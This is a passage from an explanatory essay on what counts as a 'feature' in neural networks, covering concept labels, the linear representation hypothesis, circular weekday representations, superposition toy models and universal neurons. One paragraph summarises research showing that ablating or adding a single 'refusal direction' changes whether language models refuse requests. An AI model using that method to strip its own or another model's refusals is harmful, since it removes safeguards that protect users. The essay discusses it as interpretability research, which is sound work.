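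To decide what would count as success, they adopt a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, whose *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

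This is stricter than requiring a good label, because it requires an intervention as well as a pattern of activity. But the first condition, read literally, requires only sensitivity. A latent that fires on coffee and coffins is active for every instance of coffee, and one that fires on nearly every token is active for nearly every instance of anything. Anthropic's evidence has the opposite weakness, since its labels did reasonably well on specificity and badly on sensitivity. A workable version of the condition would need thresholds for both sensitivity and specificity. Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He thinks there is only very weak evidence that individual units represent them, because the units often respond only weakly to the concept and don't share its functional role.

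In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an earlier language model from Google, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described one way that a wrong label can look right. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in each of several datasets. The top sentences within a dataset often seemed to share a simple concept, but the concept differed between datasets. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons. This was partly because each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so a neuron with a complicated pattern of responses can look simple within it.

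The same thing could happen with "coff". If the passages given to the labelling model mention coffee but not coffins, "references to coffee" fits them as well as the correct description does. The label would also score well, because it is tested only on more passages of the same kind. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets. For "coff", though, the most informative test would be a list of words chosen to separate the two descriptions, and someone would have to suspect the alternative to make that list.

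### Structures without names

Elhage and colleagues objected that AlphaFold might rely on a chemical structure unknown to chemists, and even a perfect labelling procedure wouldn't answer this objection. If a chemist described the structure five years later, the definition would imply that the network gained a feature that day, although none of its weights had changed. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and he notes that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. His account of human concepts is sensible, but it makes them a poor basis for saying what is inside a network.

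Requiring only that a feature be nameable in principle would exclude almost nothing, since people can name even "cat face or car front or cat leg" and "whatever makes this latent fire". Allowing only names that pick out a single, natural concept would avoid this, but it would make the definition circular unless there is an independent way to tell one concept from a mixture. The objection also applies beyond imaginary chemistry, because image networks use patterns that people can't name, which a later section covers.

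People can also name the same thing at several levels of detail. A photograph of a greyhound is a photograph of a dog, a mammal and an animal, and the definition doesn't determine whether a network that recognises it has one feature or four. Bau and colleagues had to settle such matters by hand when they assembled their list of concepts. They ignored distinctions such as left and right, and removed 29 words they considered too general, such as "machine" for "car". Anthropic's SAEs had latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and for popular tourist attractions, and both fired on the bridge. People can't tell from the names which of these concepts the model uses, or whether it uses both. That depends on facts about the model, such as whether later layers treat the bridge differently from the Eiffel Tower.

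A more modest position is that nameability is a goal of explanation, not a condition for being a feature. Researchers want descriptions that people can understand, so it is reasonable to prefer an SAE whose latents are easier to name, other things being equal. On this view, a latent with no good label may still represent a feature that nobody has explained yet. This seems the better way to use the scores, but relying on them is still risky. An SAE that found AlphaFold's unknown structure would get a low score for that latent, and by this measure it would look worse than an SAE that had missed the structure.

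## Days of the week: a feature as a direction

Whether a concept has a name depends on people, so some researchers define features by the geometry of the network instead. They define a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, which covers both neurons and latents. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

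### Kings and queens

Before the idea of a feature as a direction became popular, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that each relation between words had its own characteristic offset in a language model's word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". In invented numbers, suppose that "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3), "king" is (4, 1) and "queen" is (4, 3). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2), and the same step leads from "king" to "queen", so it is natural to call (0, 2) a gender direction.

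The arithmetic is less reliable than its most famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, was reportedly correct on 75 per cent of the analogy questions in one collection, but on fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

Elhage and colleagues turned the idea into a general claim about activation vectors. In a linear representation, each feature has a direction d and, on a given input, a strength s, and the activation vector is

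x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

An SAE is trained to find a sum of this form, but the claim here is that the network's activations are such a sum, which could be true even if nobody found the directions. Only the step from the features' strengths to the activations has to be linear. The strengths themselves can be complicated functions of the input, such as how strongly a photograph shows a cat, given its pixels. Elhage and colleagues expected linear representations because networks consist mostly of weighted sums. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, but a feature stored in some other way might take several layers to recover.

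### Reading a feature and writing it

Researchers had been using "linear" in three senses, and it wasn't clear how these were related. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out to separate and then reconnect them:

- In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", all lie along the same line.
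- In the measurement sense, a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates predicts the concept, for example whether a text is in English or French.
- In the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector changes the concept in the output. A model that would have continued "He is the" with "king" now continues it with "queen".

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are possible outputs that differ only in that concept. We can therefore identify gender from pairs such as "king" and "queen" without looking inside the model. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

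The invented layer from the first section shows why measurement and intervention can require different vectors. Suppose it has only two features, cats with direction (1, 0) and cars with direction (0.6, 0.8). To add one unit of car to an activation vector, a researcher adds (0.6, 0.8). To measure how much car the vector contains, the researcher multiplies its coordinates by a list of weights and adds up the results. The car direction is a poor choice of weights, because it gives 3 for a photograph of a cat, (5, 0), when it should give 0. The right weights are (0, 1.25), which give 0 for any amount of cat and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 for one unit of car. For (8, 4), which is five units of cat plus five of car, they correctly give 5.

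So the vector used to read the car feature and the vector used to write it are 37 degrees apart. If a researcher trained a classifier to detect cars and then steered the network by adding the classifier's weights, (0, 1.25), the car feature would rise by about 1.56 and the cat feature would fall by about 0.94.

The two vectors would be the same if the features were perpendicular. Park and colleagues therefore change the rule for measuring angles. Their causal inner product is a way of multiplying vectors that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and using it is equivalent to changing coordinates. In the example, the change replaces each activation vector (a, b) with (a − 0.75b, 1.25b). The cat direction remains (1, 0), the car direction becomes (0, 1), and (0, 1) now both reads and writes cars. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that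 builds on this work, writes out the change for a language model's last layer. The model's output probabilities stay the same because the vectors for the possible next words change to compensate.

Park's group tested the theory on LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta, and found linear representations of concepts such as gender, translation between languages, and the relation between a country and its capital. They did not find one for the relation between a part and its whole.

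Word pairs limit what the theory covers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness doesn't correspond to any particular pair of words, and that one pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different chess pieces. In a later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

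Lee and colleagues raise two further problems with the theory. It applies only to the last layer, where the model compares its activation vector directly with the vectors for possible next words, but experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Also, random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so finding that separable concepts are perpendicular is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears.

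### Several hypotheses with one name

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, and that we can tell these objects apart by how they behave when the coordinates change.

Suppose someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation vector in the invented layer and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate. The network still computes the same function. The vector that writes cats goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), but the vector that reads cats goes from (1, −0.75) to (0.5, −0.75) to cancel the doubling. Mathematically, the two vectors belong to different spaces, a vector space and its dual. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to treat them as interchangeable.

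The same change reduces the angle between the cat and car directions from 53 degrees to 34, so the angle is not a property of the function the network computes. Yao and colleagues give an example from attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates one token to another. Attention multiplies a "query" vector by a "key" vector. In the standard form of attention, transforming all the queries and applying the opposite transformation to all the keys leaves every output unchanged, so the angles between keys depend partly on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights.

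A group action specifies exactly which changes of coordinates count as redescriptions of the same object. Yao and colleagues want researchers who make a claim about a representation to state the group action, the kind of object they are describing, the procedure that produced the object, and the property they claim it has.

One of Yao and colleagues' main examples is the refusal direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether language models refuse requests. They took the difference between the average activation vectors for two sets of prompts. In one intervention, they added this vector to the model's activation vectors, so its length mattered. In the other, they scaled it to length one and removed each activation vector's component along it, so only the line it lies on mattered. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues don't dispute either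 result, but they object to combining them into the claim that there is a single refusal direction. A displacement of a particular length and a line are different kinds of object, so that claim is stronger than either experiment establishes.

In the invented layer, the cat photograph (5, 0) has a component of 3 along the car direction, although it contains no car. Subtracting that component to remove cars leaves (3.2, −2.4), for which the correct reading vector gives a car value of −3 instead of 0. The error would be much smaller in a real layer whose feature directions are nearly perpendicular, but whether they are depends on the coordinates.

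Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in it are facts about the network people actually use. But then the claim is only about that set of weights, and anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the same geometry appears when training is repeated with a different random start. They also consider the complaint that they are only relabelling assumptions researchers already make. They answer that stating the assumptions can sharpen a dispute. For example, critics could ask whether Park's group used the right inner product because the group had specified it.

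### Seven days on a circle

In the word-vector examples, each feature needs only one direction. Days of the week are more complicated because they repeat. If a network placed them along a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends would be far apart even though Sunday is the day before Monday. A circle would put them next to each other, but it needs two dimensions.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such features in language models. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs, and its dimension is the length of the list. This is very permissive, since anyone could join two unrelated one-dimensional features together and call them one two-dimensional feature. They therefore add a test. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits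 it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of places are an example, if knowing one says nothing about the other.
- The parts never occur together. The breed of a dog is an example, if each breed has its own axis and no dog has two breeds.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A continuous circle is irreducible. Knowing the horizontal coordinate of a point on the circle narrows the vertical coordinate to at most two values, however the axes are turned, so the coordinates are never independent. Both coordinates are also non-zero at almost every point, which rules out the other kind of split.

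Real activation vectors never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely the vectors meet them. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one part carries about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall close to zero along any one axis. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

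Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidates. Two latents at right angles could rebuild every point on a circle, but both would have to be active for most points, which the SAE's objective penalises. Training is therefore likely to produce many latents that point to different places on the circle. These latents have similar directions, so the researchers grouped latents by similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the shapes that appeared.

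In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century are each arranged in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also has circles of days and months. If a circle is one feature, no single entry in the SAE's list corresponds to it.

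They then checked whether models use the circles. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with every combination of starting day or month and number of steps, up to one full cycle. The models answered this many correctly:

| | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so having them isn't enough to do it. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the token that names the starting day. They found the plane in which the days form a circle, moved the point for, say, Monday to where Friday should be, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for Friday almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation vector.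 In Mistral, they also tried points all over the plane and found that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

The intervention also worked fairly well in the SAE's plane, which was found from ordinary text rather than these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the model's preference between the old and new answers by 2.01 units, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the prompts. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a shift of 2.32, but the plane fitted to the prompts at layer 8 had almost no effect. This suggests that the SAE had found something more stable than a pattern in one set of prompts.

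The interventions averaged away everything outside the plane, so they show that the circle is enough for the model to identify the day, but not that the model normally uses only the circle. Engels and colleagues admit that their definition is purely statistical, so a structure could satisfy it without affecting the output. They also found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

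### What the model does with the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. This differs from moving a point around a circle, which seems an obvious way to add days. Small networks trained only on modular addition do something similar to the circle method, as a later section describes.

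They located the sum in the model's 18th layer, at the last token of the question, where information about the month and the number of steps comes together. When they copied the relevant part of the activation vector from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied that part from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Even when the model gave a wrong answer to "twenty months after October", this method often showed that it had computed the correct sum, 30. They found a circle of months at the token for "August", but no reliable circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

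These results are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the earlier token, before the model had used it to work out the starting day. But they count against the further claim that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in such tasks, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. They don't favour one-dimensional features either, because the model represents the sum using several circles, with periods such as 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition.

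### Addition and scaling

The work on circles prompted Chris Olah to revise the definition of a linear representation. In Anthropic's notes of July 2024, he wrote that the account in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together the claim that features are one-dimensional and the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thinks the latter is much more important, and that it has two parts:

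- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their contributions.
- Intensity as scaling: making a feature more intense lengthens its contribution without turning it.

A circular representation of the days of the week can still be linear, in the sense that features add and scale. Moving outwards from the centre through Tuesday means more Tuesday, and the day changes only when the angle does. Olah argues that most interpretability research could continue with little change if features turned out to have several dimensions, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if they didn't add and scale. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

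If every ray has a fixed meaning, one could also treat each ray as a separate one-dimensional feature. Olah asks what makes the circle a single multi-dimensional feature instead, and suggests continuity as a test. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single feature. Engels and colleagues had found a hint of this in Mistral, where the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the point for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

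Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested continuity more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but the largest shift for a clock time was about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the plane moved the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane.

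Gupta and colleagues also moved the point around the circle in small, equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. When they made the same movement close to the output, the change was smooth, which explains why an earlier experiment by other researchers had seemed to show continuity. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. As they acknowledge, the uneven change comes partly from the model having seven separate words for the days. A concept with only seven values is also an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, and colours might give a different result.

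By Olah's test, this makes the weekdays look like several one-dimensional features. Some other results support his general account of linearity. Gupta's group placed each of the seven days after the same passage of ordinary text. Changing the passage mainly shifted all seven points together, as expected if the model adds context and day. When a sentence made the day less certain, the point moved inwards along a ray, as expected if length represents intensity.

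But the weekdays seem to behave like a single variable that can take seven values. They can't be seven independent features that add up within the plane, because if they were evenly spaced, the sum of Monday and Wednesday would point exactly at Tuesday. In the experiments on uncertainty, sentences that mentioned two days mostly produced points close to the ray of one day or the other, not in between. Engels's definition doesn't handle this case well. Days are alternatives, like breeds of dog, which would make them reducible, but they score as irreducible because they share a plane instead of having an axis each.

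### Which directions are features

All of this research began with features someone had already identified, such as gender, refusal or the days of the week. The definition doesn't pick these out, because every activation vector has a direction, and so does every sum of directions. In the invented layer, "cat plus car" has the direction (1.6, 0.8), which fits the definition as well as (1, 0) does, so the definition includes the mixtures that Elhage and colleagues wanted to exclude.

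The formula for a linear representation doesn't exclude them either. Yao and colleagues point out that mixing the directions together and applying the inverse mixing to the strengths gives the same activation vectors. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

So the definition describes a format. If a feature is by definition a direction, then "features are directions" is true of every network and predicts nothing. If features can be identified another way, such as with Park's word pairs, the claim has content and can be tested. The test is operational and not circular, but it belongs to the combined definition, "a concept that we can identify in the input and that the network represents as a direction", which has the problems with names described in the previous section.

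Another approach adds conditions that most sets of directions would fail. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires that no strength be negative, that only a limited number of features be active on any input, and that the strengths be recoverable from the activation vector. The limit on active features rules out most of the sets that fail, and the section on autoencoders examines how well sparsity narrows the choice.

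### Some features or all of them

Lewis Smith's 2024 essay distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some of the features networks use are directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. As of 2026, the evidence for the weak form looks very different from the evidence for the strong form.

The strong form has several apparent counterexamples. If a circle of days or months is one feature, then not every feature is a single direction, although the results on weekdays have made that example less clear. Lee and colleagues also list research that found spirals in how three language models represent numbers. Olah's revised definition can accommodate at least the circles, so a strong claim that all features add and scale could survive them. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, pose a more serious problem for that claim. Csordás and colleagues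 found that some of these networks represent an item's position in the sequence by concentric shells, like the layers of an onion. Distance from the centre then indicates the item's position rather than a feature's intensity, so scaling no longer corresponds to intensity. The survey includes no comparable case for the transformers behind current language models.

Many examples support the weak form, including the sentiment of film reviews, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. A single valid example proves the weak form as stated, so the interesting question is which features are directions, and in which networks. Lee and colleagues complain that no counterexample can refute a claim about "some" features, because its supporters can always say the counterexample wasn't one of them. They also warn against using the weak form to justify a method, since a result about gender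 in the last layer of one model gives no reason to expect a direction for deception in the middle of another.

They propose replacing the general hypothesis with specific ones. A researcher would name the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the error they would tolerate, and would then claim either that a weighted sum can recover the feature or that the model also uses it. Testing the first claim requires a classifier, and testing the second requires an intervention. These specific hypotheses are easy to refute but less general. There would be thousands of them, and so far there is no good explanation of why some hold and others don't. In two language models, researchers found a linear representation of the relation between a country and its capital, but not of the relation between a company and its chief executive. One clue is that such representations tended to appear for pairs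 that often occur together in the training data.

The choice of data matters even for a concept as simple as the number three. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied 46 image networks using pictures of dots, spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits. Within each kind of picture, they matched similar images of two and three and checked whether the differences between each pair's activation vectors pointed the same way. In every network and for every kind of picture, the differences aligned more than chance would predict. But a direction taken from one kind of picture and tested on another beat chance in only 47 per cent of cases. The figure was 18 per cent for the change from dry to wet and 82 per cent for the change from ancient to modern.

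Networks trained on images paired with captions did better than those trained only to classify images. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. In one classifying network, the direction from two to three fingers had an average cosine of 0.59 with the corresponding changes in other pictures of fingers, but 0.03 with those in pictures of dots. In SigLIP, which was trained on captioned images, the figures were 0.86 and 0.22. If a feature is a concept, the classifying network has one feature here with at least two directions, but if a feature is a direction, it has at least two features that people call "three".

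## Five features in two dimensions: a feature as what a larger network would give a neuron

Elhage and colleagues defined a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large neural network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred this to definitions based on names, which depend on what people understand, and to definitions based on directions, which count every mixture of features as a feature. They proposed it alongside experiments in which a small network stored more features than it had dimensions, as if it were imitating a larger network with room for all of them.

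### Five numbers squeezed into two

In the simplest experiment, a network compresses a list of numbers and then tries to restore it. The input x is a list of five numbers, each of which is the strength of one feature. Elhage and colleagues generated these lists artificially. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W, which leaves only two numbers, h = Wx. It then restores five numbers from these two:

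x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in two-dimensional space, and h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns exchanged) gives the dot product of h with each direction. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The network then adds a bias b to each of the five results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

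Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, a weighted sum of squared errors:

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + I₅(x₅ − x′₅)²

The researchers choose the weights I, which they call importances, because some features matter more than others in a real task. For example, a network that has to tell dog breeds apart gains a lot from detecting floppy ears.

How many features the trained network represents, and in which directions, depends on the sparsity. If all five features are always present, the network gives perpendicular directions to the two most important and ignores the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, with directions that form a regular pentagon.

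None of this happens without the ReLU. Representing another feature reduces the loss, but if its direction overlaps with others, the features interfere with each other. In a purely linear network, this interference always raises the loss by more than the extra feature lowers it. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative half of the interference. For example, if one feature of an opposite pair is active at strength 1, the other's output is −1 before the ReLU and 0, the correct value, after it.

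### The arithmetic of the pentagon

Features 1 to 5 are arranged in order around the pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. In this example, every direction has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447. The dot product of a direction with itself is therefore 1.447. With either neighbour it is 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, and with either of the other two it is 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171.

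If feature 1 alone is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbours read 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the readings of the other two are negative, so ReLU turns them into 0. The network has restored five numbers exactly from two. It does less well when two features are active at once:

| Active at strength 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
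| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, both readings are too high, but the network still outputs the right pair. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, each reading is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes 0, so both are missing from the output. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447. No other way of reading h would help, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector along direction 2, so h is the same as if feature 2 alone were active at strength 0.618.

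The chosen lengths and biases also distort weak features. A feature active alone at strength 0.5 comes out as only 0.28. The trained networks had to restore weak features as well as strong ones. Elhage and colleagues describe these networks' negative biases as slight, and slight biases let some interference through.

These errors are tolerable because sparsity makes them rare. At 90 per cent sparsity, 59 per cent of inputs contain none of the five features, 33 per cent contain exactly one, and only 8 per cent contain two or more. At 99 per cent sparsity, about one input in a thousand contains two or more. A network that kept two features and ignored the other three would miss at least one feature in 27 per cent of inputs at 90 per cent sparsity.

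### A small network imitating a larger one

Elhage and colleagues interpret x as the activation vector of an imagined larger network, with one neuron for each feature. The two numbers in h carry almost the same information, as long as few features are active at once. In this sense the small network simulates the larger one, with some noise.

Networks also have to compute with their features, so the researchers trained a network with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. Calculating one absolute value takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so giving every feature its own neurons would take 200. When the features were often present, each of the 40 neurons served a single feature. As the researchers made the features rarer, neurons began to serve several, at first only among the less important features, until every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate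 levels of rarity, the network contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does. The researchers therefore hypothesized that the networks people use noisily simulate larger networks in which few neurons are active at a time.

If the hypothesis is right, it is natural to define the small network's features as the larger network's neurons. This definition handles the two cases that were problems for the competing definitions. An unknown chemical structure can be a feature of AlphaFold's inputs, because the definition doesn't depend on whether people understand it. And "cat plus car" presumably isn't a feature, because a network with enough neurons would use one for cats and another for cars.

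### How large, and trained on what?

In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues explain that the definition applies to one feature at a time. Something is a feature if it would get its own neuron in a network of some size. They don't claim that any network is large enough for every feature, and they think that arbitrarily large networks may still hold a large fraction of their features in superposition. Suppose the number of features with their own neurons is the square root of the number of neurons, and the most important features come first. A network with 10,000 neurons would then have neurons for 100 features, and one with a million neurons would have them for 1,000. Every feature would eventually get its own neuron as networks grew, but the share of neurons with a single feature would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent between these two networks.

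With "sufficiently large" defined this way, researchers can confirm that something is a feature but never rule it out, because a property with no neuron in the largest network trained so far might get one in a larger network. Elhage and colleagues say the definition is useful for curve detectors, which researchers find in a range of networks above some minimum size, but unhelpful for the much more common case of features observed only in superposition. Researchers most need a definition for these features. The definition could also count too many things as features, because a large enough network might have a neuron for every example in its training data.

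The definition also doesn't specify which features a given network represents. In the first experiment, when all five features are always present, the trained network doesn't represent the three least important ones, although they still count as features. Researchers therefore need a second test to find out whether a small network represents a given feature.

The larger network's neurons also depend on what it is trained on. A neuron for floppy ears would probably appear in a network trained to recognise dogs, but not in one trained on satellite photographs. The natural choice is to train the larger network on the small network's own data and task. Whether a property counts as a feature then depends on that data and task, so the same property of the same photograph could be a feature for one network and not for another. This seems acceptable, as long as researchers say which training they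 mean.

Whether a property gets its own neuron may depend on a network's architecture as well as its size. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who repeated some of the experiments, found that the conditions for superposition look quite different with different activation functions, the simple functions such as ReLU that a layer applies to each number. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their small networks by penalising the activations, though this raised the loss. They also expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of their neurons on each input and can therefore have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

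### What counts as dedicating a neuron

A neuron can be more or less dedicated to one feature. In the absolute-value experiment, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron would nearly always indicate the main feature, while weak ones could indicate any of them. Someone has to decide how much a neuron may respond to a second feature and still count as dedicated.

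A more basic difficulty is that recognising a dedicated neuron requires knowing what counts as one property. This seems to be the source of the circularity that Elhage and colleagues concede but don't explain. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 is dedicated only if "cat face or car front or cat leg" counts as one property rather than three. A larger network doesn't remove the problem, because the same question arises for each of its neurons. Counting every "or" as a mixture would also be wrong, because the dog-head neuron combines left-facing and right-facing heads but still detects one property.

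The word "reliably" suggests a test that doesn't require judging whether a neuron responds to one thing or several. Researchers could train many networks, look for neurons that recur in all of them, and call whatever those neurons respond to a feature. This would work if polysemantic neurons combined different things in each network. Elhage and colleagues considered using such a comparison to detect polysemantic neurons, but their experiments gave a reason to doubt it would work, because which features share a dimension depends strongly on which ones occur together in the data. Networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that always appear together and opposite directions to features that never do. Networks trained on the same photographs might therefore form the same mixtures. Recurrence is some evidence that a neuron is dedicated to one property, but researchers would still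 need a standard for what counts as one property.

The toy networks can't supply that standard, because the researchers decided in advance what the features were. They called the entries of x features because they imagined each entry as a neuron in the larger network, so the definition is part of the set-up. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they can study these networks only because they know the features, whereas nobody has such a list for a real network. In one experiment, two features always occurred together and the network had room for only one. It represented their combination, (a + b)/√2, and ignored the difference between them. The researchers knew the network had merged two features because they had created both, but someone who saw only the trained network would have found only one feature.

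### Neurons that recur across networks

Nobody can train the imagined network, but researchers can check how reliably real networks develop the same neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in the random seed used to start training. They kept the architecture and data the same to give neurons the best possible chance of recurring.

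They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most closely. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the other models' neurons together, and subtracted the resulting correlations, because if a neuron matched a random mixture just as well, there would be nothing special about individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5, though they admitted that this threshold was arbitrary.

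In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and about 4 per cent in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical texts. Eighteen of the 26 letters had neurons that fire most strongly on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it.

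These neurons are the best candidates for dedicated neurons in GPT-2, but they also show how hard it is to decide what counts as "dedicated". For example, "the letter f, and to a lesser extent words that begin with f" could be one property or two. Many universal neurons also had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. A property with 105 dedicated neurons still counts as having a dedicated neuron, but Gurnee and colleagues were surprised that the model would use so many. They suggest that duplicates may all respond to the same common feature while each also responds to different rare ones, in which case none would be strictly dedicated. Alternatively, the duplicates may make independent errors that average out. Few pairs had nearly identical weights, which fits both explanations.

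The results suggest that most features can't be found by looking at GPT-2's neurons. They don't refute the definition, since GPT-2 may be too small to give each feature its own neuron.

"Reliably" could also require that a neuron keep its role as training continues. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Over 80 per cent of the universal neurons persisted, and removing universal neurons significantly changed the models' predictions. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracked the set of neurons that carries a single construct in a model trained on code, checking it every 1,000 steps. The model's behaviour settled, but the neurons responsible for it kept changing. The two findings are compatible because the construct in the code model was carried by thousands of neurons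 rather than one of its own, and the definition doesn't cover how stable the neurons behind such a construct will be.

### Whether neurons get cleaner with size

Elhage and colleagues asked in 2022 whether superposition would disappear if networks became large enough. The best evidence so far comes from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which covers language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. The researchers paired neurons across separately trained models when each was the other's closest match by correlation, and called them Rosetta neurons. Unlike Gurnee's group, they compared models from different families, with different architectures and training data.

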